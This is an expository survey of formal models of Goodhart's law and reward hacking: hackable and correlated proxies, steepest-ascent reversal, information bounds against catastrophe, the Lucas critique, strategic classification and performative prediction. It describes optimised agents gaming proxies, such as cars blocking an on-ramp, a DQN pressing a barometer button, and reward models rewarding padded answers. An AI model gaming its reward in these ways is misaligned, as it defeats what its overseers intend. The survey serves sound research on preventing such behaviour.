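A pair of reward functions is *unhackable* if no change of policy increases the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. A change that leaves either reward the same doesn't count as hacking. The definition makes no assumption about the order in which training tries policies, because reinforcement learning is too unpredictable for that.

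The table applies the definition to a robot that either always or never cleans a given room. The numbers are the points for the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen.

| Goal (G) | Proxy (M) | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone beats the other two rooms by M but loses by G |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom beat the kitchen by M but lose by G |

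A proxy can safely leave out some details, but a modest change in what the owner values can make the same proxy hackable.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The pair in the top row becomes hackable once the robot may choose at random. Suppose it cleans each room half of the time. If it switches to cleaning the attic 60% of the time and never cleaning the kitchen, M rises by 0.1 and G falls by 0.4.

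Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly all pairs of reward functions are hackable. They call a reward function *trivial* if it gives every policy the same return, and two reward functions *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. If a set of policies contains some policy and every slight variation of it, then a pair is unhackable on that set only if one of the functions is trivial or the two are equivalent. This condition holds for the set of all policies, and also for the set of policies whose proxy return is within some small distance of the maximum. Excluding policies that do badly by the proxy therefore doesn't prevent hacking.

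The reason is geometric. If G and M increase in different directions, then from any point with space around it, some small step increases M and decreases G. The pair is unhackable only if no such step exists, so G and M must increase in the same direction. Because returns are linear, each function's direction is the same at every point, so G and M then order every pair of policies the same way.

Two reward functions can be hackable even if their directions differ only slightly. Suppose the proxy M gives one point per clean room, while the owner's G gives 1.1 points for the kitchen and one for each other room. The robot starts by cleaning each room half of the time, then cleans the attic 10.5 percentage points more often and the kitchen 10 percentage points less often. M rises by 0.005 and G falls by 0.005, so the pair is hackable. Yet a robot that maximises M cleans every room every time,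 which is also the best policy by G.

### Finite sets of policies

If there are only finitely many policies, the points have gaps between them, and small steps of this kind may not exist. Skalse and colleagues proved that in this case every goal has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line.

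The proof gradually turns G's direction until it points the opposite way. When two policies first tie, no ranking has yet been reversed, so the reward function at that moment is unhackable and differs from G. If all the points lie on one line, however, they all tie at once, and the reward function is trivial. For example, suppose the robot's only choice is whether to clean the attic never, half of the time or always. Every reward function ranks these three policies in that order, in the reverse order or as equal, so any reward function that ties two of them ties all three.

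The correction rarely matters in practice. A more serious limitation is that the theorem shows only that an unhackable proxy exists. To find it by this method, the designer would have to start from G, which she doesn't know.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis to a planner that has the right reward function but a slightly wrong model of how the world responds to its actions. On large sets of policies, almost any error in the model can again reverse some ranking. On finite sets, there is no general guarantee that a safe exception exists.

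### Does hackability capture Goodhart's law?

If training steadily raises the proxy and ends in reversal or net harm, the pair must be hackable, because two of the policies reached during training satisfy the definition. An unhackable proxy therefore rules out both outcomes, but it doesn't rule out shortfall. In the top row of the table, for example, the robot can earn the maximum proxy score of 2 and leave the kitchen dirty.

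The connection is weak in the other direction, because a proxy can be hackable without being a case of Goodhart's law. The proxy that slightly undervalues the kitchen is hackable, although maximising it gives a perfect result. Shoe size is hackable as a measure of programming skill, although it was never a good measure. Almost all clear non-cases of Goodhart's law would count as hackable too, since few real measures rank every possible policy exactly as the goal does. Strathern's sentence also requires the measure to work at first, which hackability does not.

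Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. They think the main problem is its symmetry. Policies with a low proxy return and a high goal return are enough to make a pair hackable, but training on the proxy is unlikely to find them. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't happen to solve climate change on the way. They nevertheless conclude that rewards learned from human feedback are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". This doesn't follow, as the dishwashing example shows. Hackability means only that the proxy isn't guaranteed to be safe under every possible course of training, which is a much weaker claim, though still useful to know.

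One remedy is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for planners by counting a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than some tolerance ε on both scores. A tolerance of 0.05 would make the proxy acceptable in the undervalued kitchen example, because no change of policy raises M and lowers G by more than 0.05 each. The paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can safely look. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability of what happens next, and the tolerance is 1, the safe limit is about 11 steps. At 100 steps, the worst-case reversal is almost 50 points.

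### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition closer to what people mean by reward hacking. They argue that it should separate reasonable proxies from reward functions that were never any good. For example, optimising the negative of the goal will do harm, but nobody would call that hacking a proxy. They also argue that the definition should set a threshold for how bad the result must be, because a mediocre result is not necessarily hacking.

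They do both with a *base policy*, such as the way people already drive, or a language model before its developers train it on rewards. A *correlated proxy* has a positive correlation r with the goal over the base policy's visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy leads to a lower goal return than the base policy's.

This definition describes net harm, relative to the base policy, from a proxy that was informative beforehand. It fits the clear cases much better than hackability does. It includes the cobra bounty if cobra skins were a fair sign of progress before anyone paid for them. It excludes shoe size and the proxy that undervalues the kitchen. It also excludes cases of shortfall or reversal in which the final policy still beats the base policy, so it captures only the most serious of the informal claims.

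The definition does less well when we change a detail that should not matter, such as the time of day a reward is given. Suppose a robot decides every morning whether to clean the kitchen, and cleans it on half of all days. The proxy gives a point in the morning if the robot cleans. The goal gives a point in the evening if the kitchen is clean. Both give the same total every day, so they rank all policies identically. But they never give a point at the same time, so their correlation over mornings and evenings is −1/3, and the definition doesn't count the proxy as correlated. Correlating daily totals would solve the problem here, and the problem doesn't arise when a reward model scores a complete answer at once.

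### What the correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy return minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy gives a lower bound on the improvement in the goal. The more strongly the proxy correlates with the goal, the smaller the penalty can be. The penalty is based on chi-squared divergence, which Kwa recommended limiting instead of using a KL penalty.

A bound of this kind takes only a few lines to derive. Let D be the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's visit frequencies and those of the base policy, and measure all gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Standardised M minus r times standardised G is the part of the proxy that the goal doesn't account for. Under the base policy it has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so its average can rise by at most D√(1 − r²). Therefore

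gain in M − r × gain in G ≤ D√(1 − r²)

gain in G ≥ (gain in M − D√(1 − r²)) / r

With r = 0.8 and D = 1, for example, the goal is certain to improve if the proxy rises by more than 0.6. If the proxy rises by 0.9, the goal rises by at least 0.375.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the new policy spends more time in states that the base policy rarely visits. Suppose the base policy spends a millionth of its time in some state and the new policy spends half its time there. D is then about 500, and the proxy would have to rise by more than 300 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. If the base policy never reaches the state, D is infinite and there is no guarantee. This is reasonable, because a correlation under the base policy is no evidence about states that policy never visits.

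Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the probabilities of actions. Based on the theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising changes in visit frequencies instead, which also depend on the states that the actions lead to. For example, a driver who takes one wrong turn and otherwise drives normally chooses almost the same actions as before, but spends the rest of the day on different roads.

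### Experiments with correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on three realistic simulations, a small grid world and a language model trained from human feedback. In the traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is to minimize total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the autonomous cars drive like people, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes.

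Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used the same simulations in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* and described what happens when a program optimises the proxy.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Optimised behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Keep traffic flowing | Rewards average speed | Cars block the on-ramp so that others cannot join the highway |
| Manage a pandemic | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns continue when infections are low |
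| Give insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts too much weight on the cost of treatment | The patient's health suffers |
| Water tomatoes in a grid world | All tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler | Many tomatoes stay dry |

In all five settings, Laidlaw and colleagues found that proxy and goal were correlated under the base policy, but that optimising the proxy broke the correlation and produced a policy that scored lower on the goal than the base policy. A penalty on visit frequencies prevented this and improved on the base policy in every setting. With penalties on action probabilities, they found it hard in some settings to prevent hacking while still allowing a worthwhile improvement. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than the KL version, and often scored higher on the goal. These results show that the definition applies to known examples of reward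 hacking, but not how common such cases are, because other researchers had designed most of the environments to study reward hacking.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied base policies that were too weak for such penalties to work well, and repaired the proxy instead. Their method collects comparisons between the optimised behaviour and the base policy's behaviour, and uses them to correct the proxy, mainly where it had given too much reward. It matched or beat the best of Laidlaw's penalties in every environment. But it had extra information about the goal, and the comparisons came from a simulation, not from people.

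They prove that the repaired proxy meets both definitions of safety once the optimised policy stops changing, provided the comparisons are noiseless and of a particular kind. But they apply Skalse's definition to only two policies, the optimised one and the base policy. Two points always lie on a line, so unhackability here means little more than that the proxy doesn't rank these two policies in the wrong order.

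Another weakness is that many reward functions have the same correlation with a given one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that Laidlaw's method optimises one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee for the others with the same correlation. Its own method trains the agent for the worst case among all of these reward functions, and narrows the set using any knowledge of the features that the reward depends on.

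### A geometric explanation of reversal

Laidlaw's definition compares the policy at the end of training with the base policy. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain what happens during training and why performance on the goal often rises before it falls.

The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. Karwowski and colleagues expect training to resemble *steepest ascent*, which moves through the shape in M's direction until it hits a face, then continues along the face in whatever direction raises M fastest. If the angle between the directions of G and M is less than 90°, the first stretch always raises G. The path turns each time it hits a face, and G may fall after any turn.

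Suppose a robot cleans the kitchen with probability x and the bedroom with probability y. The proxy is M = 3x + y. But someone works night shifts and sleeps in the bedroom during the day, so the goal is G = 3x − y. The possible values of (x, y) form a square, and the angle between G and M is 36.9°. The robot starts by cleaning each room half of the time.

| Stage | x | y | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
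| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Path reaches the side of the square | 1 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

At first the robot gains so much from cleaning the kitchen more often that the extra noise in the bedroom hardly matters. Once it always cleans the kitchen, it can raise M only by making more noise, which lowers G.

This is still an improvement on the starting point. If the noise is worse, so that G = x − 2y, the angle is 82° and the goal rises from −0.5 to −0.33 and then falls to −1. The model therefore produces reversal and net harm even though it has no heavy tails and the proxy omits nothing. It requires only that the proxy is roughly right about one thing and wrong about another, and that the policy exhausts the first source of gains before the second.

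M rises more slowly on each successive stretch of the path because steepest ascent takes the fastest gains first. Karwowski and colleagues argue that G therefore becomes more likely to fall as training goes on, since a stretch that raises M only slowly may well lower G.

### How often the goal falls

Karwowski and colleagues measure reversal by the *normalised drop height*. They rescale the goal so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then subtract the final score from the highest score reached during optimisation. Their printed formula has these two terms in the wrong order. In the first robot example, G can range from −1 to 3, so the fall from 2.33 to 2 gives a normalised drop height of 0.08.

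They searched for drops in small artificial worlds, including grids, a grid with a cliff, branching trees and worlds with random connections. For each test they drew two random reward functions, took one as the goal, and gradually blended it into the other to get ten proxies. They controlled the pressure with a bonus for random behaviour. A large bonus gives a random policy, and a tiny one gives the best policy for the proxy. Of 30,400 combinations, 19.3% showed a drop. Drops were rarer when the angle between proxy and goal was small.

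The figure shows that reversal doesn't require a specially designed proxy. It doesn't estimate how often real measures fail, because people don't choose them by blending the goal with random numbers. It also counts drops of any size. The paper's measure of the effect can be positive when the goal falls from the start, which isn't a reversal, though Karwowski and colleagues say this should hardly ever happen if the angle is below 90°. They call the effect "pervasive" in a heading, but in four out of five cases optimizing the proxy fully was no worse for the goal than stopping earlier.

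### A stopping rule and its cost

The same geometry shows when to stop. Suppose a designer doesn't know G but is sure that its angle to M is at most θ. She should stop as soon as

rise in M / distance between successive policies < sin θ × (fastest possible rise in M)

Suppose a step makes an angle φ with M's direction. M then rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. Any goal within θ of M makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the step, so it still rises if φ + θ is less than 90°, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. If the step fails this test, some possible goal would fall or stop rising. (The preprint's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so anyone who implements the rule should follow the theorem.)

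In the robot example, sin 36.9° is 0.6. M rises at its fastest possible rate on the first stretch but at only 32% of that rate along the side of the square, so the designer stops at the corner between the two stretches, where G is highest. But she would also stop there if nobody slept in the bedroom and the goal were 3x + 2y. This goal is only 15° from M, and stopping at the corner leaves it at 4.33 instead of 5, a loss of 13% of its range.

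In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Fewer than a fifth of the combinations had any drop to prevent, so the rule makes sense mainly where a drop would be very harmful. It also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle, because if the true angle is larger than the designer believes, performance on the goal may drop as far as it would have without the rule.

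The rule is closely related to Laidlaw's bound. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so r = 0.8 corresponds to 36.9°, and √(1 − r²) is sin θ. Under both, the goal is safe as long as the proxy rises fast enough for the distance travelled. Karwowski and colleagues measure distance with equal weight on every state and action, and check each step separately. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the whole distance from the base policy, and give more weight to visits that the base policy rarely made. Laidlaw's version is easier to apply because people can estimate a correlation from ordinary behaviour, while an angle over all possible behaviour includes states that nobody has seen.

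### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy must contain to be safe when an extremely capable agent optimizes it. In their model, a designer writes the proxy M, and then the agent learns completely how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected M. Both M and the goal G depend only on the outcome, as when a designer rewards a cure for cancer without saying how to find one.

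They compare the result with two baselines:

- The *contemporary value* is the best expected goal value that a policy can achieve if whoever chose it knew nothing about the environment or the goal. A robot with an untrained neural network probably falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The *primordial value* is the best expected goal value that a fully informed agent achieves when it maximises a reward function unrelated to the goal. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

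Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is close to zero and well below the contemporary value. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V that lies between the two. Their main theorem states that a proxy can avoid catastrophe only if its mutual information with the goal is at least

(1/p) × KL(V ‖ v)

Here v is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. KL(V ‖ v) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability v. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the largest of these chances.

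Roughly, the KL term grows with the information needed to specify one safe outcome. But that outcome may be impossible in the actual environment, so the proxy also needs a second choice, a third, and so on. The agent has to go through about 1/p safe outcomes on average before it finds one it can reach.

With V = 0.5 and v = 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. That is only half a gigabyte, but a comparison between two outcomes gives at most one bit, so a designer who relied on comparisons would need at least 4 billion of them.

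Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers, based on how long it takes to describe outcomes, but the theorem depends on how rare safe outcomes are. Their example is an agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Describing one such record might take terabytes, and the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of them. If one record in a thousand is safe, though, about 10 bits are enough to point to a safe one, however long it is. A terabyte would be needed only if safe records were as rare as one in 2^8,000,000,000,000.

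### Can the designer use general rules?

The theorem assumes that the goal values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This excludes rules such as "avoid blackouts", which cover many outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group are equally good. In this version, p is the chance of reaching the most attainable *group*.

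They argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same environments. The multiplier 1/p depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one out of a million environments. If the outcomes in a group are always attainable together, the multiplier is a million. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one of them in 63% of environments, and the multiplier is only 1.6.

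A single group that the agent can always reach would also reduce the multiplier to 1. "The agent switches itself off and people carry on as before" might be such a group. A proxy that ranked this group highest would be safe but useless, and would need very little information. Marklund and colleagues are more interested in agents that do something valuable, but their theorem is about avoiding catastrophe, so such a proxy is a relevant exception if one exists.

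The multiplier also depends on the designer's ignorance. She has to plan for so many outcomes because she doesn't know which are attainable when she writes the proxy. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent ask about outcomes as it learns, so the designer doesn't have to specify everything in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the designer has chosen a proxy that works in the environment she knows.

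### Limited capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". They consider an agent with a KL penalty for moving away from a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies. For any limit on information about the goal, however small, the agent can beat the contemporary value with some proxy within that limit and some level of optimisation pressure. This requires only that some policies in the mixture may turn out better than others. A proxy with a fraction of a bit of information about the goal can then tilt the choice slightly in the right direction.

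If the limit on information is below what the main theorem requires, the same proxy would lead an unconstrained agent to catastrophe. The two theorems together therefore show both reversal and net harm. Both result from the agent's competence, since random behaviour would have been safe.

Marklund and colleagues say that constraining capabilities by the right amount "yields valuable outcomes", but the theorem shows only that the outcome is better than the contemporary value, possibly by a tiny amount. It doesn't show how to find the right level of pressure, or that there is a level at which the designer's existing proxy will work. Stopping rules and penalties like those of Karwowski and Laidlaw are meant to find that level, but they require information that the designer doesn't have in this model, either a limit on the angle between proxy and goal or a correlation observed under a policy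 she already trusts.

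## Models in which using the measure changes what it measures

In the models so far, each option or policy has a fixed goal value and a fixed proxy value, and optimisation only determines which option or policy someone ends up with. Goodhart's footnote described a different case, in which the relationship between money and spending broke down because banks and borrowers reacted to a new regime. Economists and computer scientists have since built models in which this can happen.

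### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that economists could not use their forecasting models to compare policies. The equations in such a model summarise how people decide what to buy, produce and invest. These decisions depend on people's expectations, which change when people learn that policy has changed. A new policy therefore changes the equations, so even perfect estimates of the old ones would be out of date.

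One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observation that output tends to be high when inflation is high. In Lucas's version, a firm sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its price rises unexpectedly, the firm has to guess whether demand for its product has grown, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which isn't. For the economy as a whole,

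output above normal = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here β is how strongly firms respond to a higher relative price, and θ is the share of unexpected price variation that is specific to single products. Suppose β is 1, θ is ½, and inflation averages 2%, as firms expect. An economist who studies this period will find that the percentage by which output exceeds normal equals (½ × inflation) − 1, with inflation in percent. She tells the central bank that 6% inflation will keep output 2% above normal. The bank tries it, firms come to expect 6%, and output returns to normal. The relationship is now (½ × inflation) − 3. If the new policy also makes the general price level more erratic, so that θ falls to ¼, the slope falls from ½ to ¼ as well.

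Inflation still correlates with output around its new average, so it still indicates how output is doing. But the bank has gained nothing by raising inflation, and the higher inflation is a net harm if people dislike inflation for its own sake.

The critique does not imply that a relationship weakens when someone uses it. Economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for new equipment as if the credit were permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has an extra reason to buy now. Using realistic interest and depreciation rates, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise the amount of equipment firms want by about seven times as much as a permanent one would. A government that trusted the old estimate would have gotten a much larger increase than it expected. None of the four outcomes associated with Goodhart's law has to follow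 from the critique.

Lucas accepted that old estimates make good short-term forecasts. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument that they also hold for policy changes so modest that the public would take a long time to notice them. Economists disagree about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. In *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, Vansteenberghe (2026) contrasts Rudebusch's 2005 finding that the critique had modest importance for models of monetary policy with Lindé's earlier argument that a standard test cannot detect it in small samples.

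### A relationship that disappears because policy works

A regularity can also disappear from the data while the mechanism behind it remains. In *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, McLeay and Tenreyro assume that the Phillips curve always holds and ask what economists would see if the central bank used it well.

Suppose inflation's deviation from its target equals output's deviation from normal plus a shock, such as a jump in oil prices. The bank wants to keep the sum of the two squared deviations small. After a shock of +2, its best response is to let output fall to 1 below normal, which leaves inflation 1 above target. After a shock of −2, it does the reverse. An economist who plots the results finds that inflation is high when output is low, although for any given shock, higher output means higher inflation.

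This regularity has collapsed under control, in Goodhart's wording, but the bank's losses are 2, compared with 4 if it had left output alone. A vanished correlation is therefore weak evidence that a policy has failed.

### Hennessy and Goodhart: altering the data

Goodhart later helped to write a formal model of his own law. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who predicts some outcome, such as whether people will repay a loan, from facts about them. Events happen in this order:

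1. The statistician fits a linear formula to honest records of past applicants.
2. She publishes the formula.
3. New applicants read it and alter their data to raise their predictions. Larger alterations cost them more.
4. She sees only the altered data and applies the formula.

Suppose each unit of reported savings adds 2 points to an applicant's score, and exaggerating by *a* units harms him as much as losing 2*a*² points would. His net gain, 2*a* − 2*a*², is largest when *a* is ½. His score is then 1 point too high, and the harm to him is equivalent to half a point. If exaggerating does him twice as much harm, the error falls to half a point. If savings instead count for only 1 point per unit, the error falls to a quarter of a point, because he exaggerates less and each exaggerated unit adds less to his score.

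Smaller coefficients therefore protect a formula from manipulation. Statisticians often avoid fitting noise in the training data by using *ridge regression*, which penalises a formula for the sum of its squared coefficients. When the costs of manipulation are quadratic, the error in the score is proportional to the same sum, so Hennessy and Goodhart conclude that a stronger penalty also reduces the damage from manipulation.

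The statistician can do better if she knows what manipulation costs. In the example, everyone exaggerates by the same half unit, whatever their true savings, so she can subtract 1 point from every score and predict as well as before. If costs depend on the percentage by which people exaggerate, she has to change the slope instead. Suppose honest records give a slope of 3, and exaggerating true savings of x by a costs 2a²/x. If she publishes a slope of 2, everyone reports 1.5 times their true savings, so scores rise by 2 × 1.5 = 3 points per unit of true savings, the same as in the honest records.

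This correction doesn't always exist. If honest records give a slope of −2 for debts and the costs are the same, publishing that slope makes people hide half of their debts, which leaves an effective slope of −1. With a steeper published slope, people hide more, and with a gentler one, the debts they still report count for less, so no published slope gives an effective slope steeper than −1.

Even after a perfect correction, each applicant in the savings example wastes half a point's worth of effort on an exaggeration that the statistician has already discounted. If he alone stopped exaggerating, his score would fall 1 point below what he deserves. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a planner who cared about this wasted effort would choose a stronger ridge penalty than a statistician who cares only about accuracy. Averaging the coefficients of different formulas also reduces the waste. If one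 formula gives a weight of 2 to savings and none to income, and another does the opposite, the average gives each a weight of 1 and halves the effort spent on manipulation.

The model captures a mild form of Goodhart's footnote. The old formula is wrong, but adding half a unit to everyone's savings doesn't change the correlation between savings and repayment. Information disappears only if people differ in ways the statistician can't see. If half of the applicants gain 1 point by exaggerating and the rest gain 2, subtracting 1.5 points leaves every score wrong by half a point. Hennessy and Goodhart mention a related model by Frankel and Kartik in which such differences make it impossible to remove the error. The statistician also needs to know the costs, and *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) develops a version of this approach that researchers can estimate from data.

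### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies yes-or-no decisions. It begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do well at school. If schools selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Their model is a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and the Contestant, who knows the rule, may change his features at a cost. The Jury wants to accept those who deserved it on their original features. The solution, called the *strategic maximum*, is the highest share of correct decisions any rule can achieve once people have responded to it.

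Suppose the pupils who deserve a place are those from homes with more than 100 books, and parents will buy up to 49 new books to get one. If the school requires 101 books, families with 52 to 100 can also buy enough to get in. If it requires 150, all the deserving families get in and no others do, because a family with 101 books needs to buy 49 and a family with 100 would need 50. The rule reaches the strategic maximum of 100%, but every deserving family with fewer than 150 books has to buy some that it doesn't want.

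Hardt and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule if costs are *separable*. Roughly, this means that each set of features is assigned a number, and changing to another set costs the difference between the two numbers, or nothing if the new number is lower. The best rule is then a single threshold on that number. For general costs, they prove that even closely approximating the strategic maximum is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that with separable costs, changing from one set of features to another must be free in at least one direction. Parents can throw away books for free, but changing a family's address costs money in either direction because the family has to move house.

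Ignoring people's responses can make a classifier much less accurate. In a spam detection experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a classifier was right 81% of the time on unaltered data but only about 54% of the time when the simulated senders could respond. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

Secrecy is an unreliable remedy because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, information about a rule leaks and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. Lucas gives another reason for openness. An economist has some hope of predicting people's response to a policy if they know what it is, but can't predict their response to a series of unexplained decisions.

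### Performative prediction

In both of these models, people change only their features, not their true quality. Predictions can also change the outcome. If a bank considers an applicant risky and charges him a high interest rate, the rate itself makes him more likely to default.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, cover all these cases by letting the data depend on the model in use. For each setting θ of a predictive model, D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results when people act on its predictions. They define two kinds of solution:

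- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would predict better on the data that it produces itself. Retraining it on those data changes nothing.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if its error on its own data is at least as small as any other model's error on the data *that* model would produce.

A version of their simplest example shows the difference. Half of the bank's applicants are risky and half are safe. At a neutral interest rate, 70% of the risky applicants and 30% of the safe ones would default. The risky group's actual default rate rises by a fifth of a percentage point for each point by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50%. The safe group's rate falls by the same amount for each point by which the prediction is below 50%.

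| Model | Predicted default rate, risky group | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to old data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

If the bank retrains its model on each new set of results, its prediction rises from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, approaching 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. If the response is abrupt, there may be no stable model. Suppose drivers avoid a road when a traffic jam is forecast and crowd onto it otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between forecasting a jam and forecasting clear traffic, and both forecasts are wrong each time.

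A sudden response is plausible because many organisations act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils' chance of graduating jumps at a cutoff in their predicted score.

A stable model can be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the one with the *largest* error on the data that results from its use, even when retraining reliably leads to it. The optimal model in the table also has a flaw, because it exaggerates the risk, which pushes more of the risky applicants into default and makes them easier to predict. Predictive accuracy is only a proxy for what a bank or its customers want, and optimising it here harms the risky applicants.

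### The causal version, with nobody to react

A correlation can also break when no one is acting strategically. In a causal diagram, air pressure has one arrow to a barometer's reading and another to the weather shortly afterwards, and no arrow connects the reading with the weather. The reading helps predict the weather because both depend on the pressure. If someone pushes the needle to "high", her action replaces the pressure as the cause of the reading, but it changes neither the pressure nor the weather.

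Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, turned this diagram into a small test for learning programs. A dog in Scotland has to decide whether to wear its coat on a walk. High and low pressure are equally common, the barometer is right 90% of the time, and the weather matches the pressure 90% of the time. The barometer also has a button that sets the reading to high. After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is

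0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

After the dog presses the button, it is 0.5. If someone set the reading by coin toss, the correlation between reading and weather would fall from 0.64 to zero.

The dog earns 8 points for walking in the sun without a coat and 4 for wearing one in the rain. It loses 8 for the wrong choice and 1 each time it waits or presses the button. These numbers give the average results of three policies:

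| If the barometer reads low, the dog … | Average reward |
|---|---|
| waits for a high reading, then goes out without a coat | 4.12 |
| goes out with a coat | 3.48 |
| presses the button, then goes out without a coat | 2.06 |

Ashton trained two standard algorithms, A2C and DQN, on this problem ten times each, without letting them observe the pressure. A2C learned to wait in all ten runs, while DQN always learned to press the button. DQN learns from a store of past experiences, and Ashton suspects that it confused walks after genuine high readings with walks after pressing the button, because the reading looks the same in both cases. This explanation is a hypothesis about one toy problem, but the result shows that an optimiser can make the mistake even when it collects its own data and has tried the button many times.

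The diagram also shows why selecting on a proxy differs from changing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that scores long answers higher because informative answers tend to be long. Picking the longest of several existing answers may find an informative one, because picking an answer doesn't change why it is long. Padding an answer makes it longer but no more informative.

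### When raising the measure raises the goal

Changing a measure is harmless if the change results from progress toward the goal. Vaccination, for example, lowers the number of smallpox cases by reducing smallpox itself. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use this idea to distinguish improvement from gaming. A rule encourages *improvement* if people's responses to it raise the true quality on average, and *gaming* otherwise.

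Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that hires programmers partly on their contributions to open-source software. Applicants who contribute more in order to get hired will improve if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers simply contribute more, the extra contributions aren't evidence of greater skill. Both explanations can fit the same records. Miller and colleagues prove that any general method for designing rules that encourage improvement could also be used to discover which variables cause which, so designers can't avoid the causal question.

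Whether targeting a measure improves what it measures depends on how much effort each way of raising the measure takes, as well as on the direction of the causal arrows. A grade is an effect of knowledge, not a cause of it, but a target for grades still makes a pupil study if she can raise her grade by a point with either two hours of study or three hours of preparing to cheat. If preparing to cheat takes only one hour, the target makes her cheat instead. This complements Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on bonuses, since the same bonus can be good or bad depending on what else the worker could do to earn it.

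### Does the law need feedback?

Models of this kind explain the failure of £M3 because they let what a given quantity of money indicates about spending change with the regime. A single fixed joint distribution of money and spending cannot represent this change. D(θ) is in effect a fixed table that lists every possible regime with its eventual results, but the Bank had data for only one row, and those data did not show what borrowers would do under a different regime.

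These models also include the stage at which the measure works, as Strathern's "ceases" requires. They are weaker on the size and direction of the damage. Hennessy and Goodhart's applicants only alter their data, so a model like theirs could represent people faking cobra skins but not breeding cobras. Performative prediction can represent breeding, because outcomes can respond, but it also allows almost any other response and yields no predictions until someone specifies D(θ).

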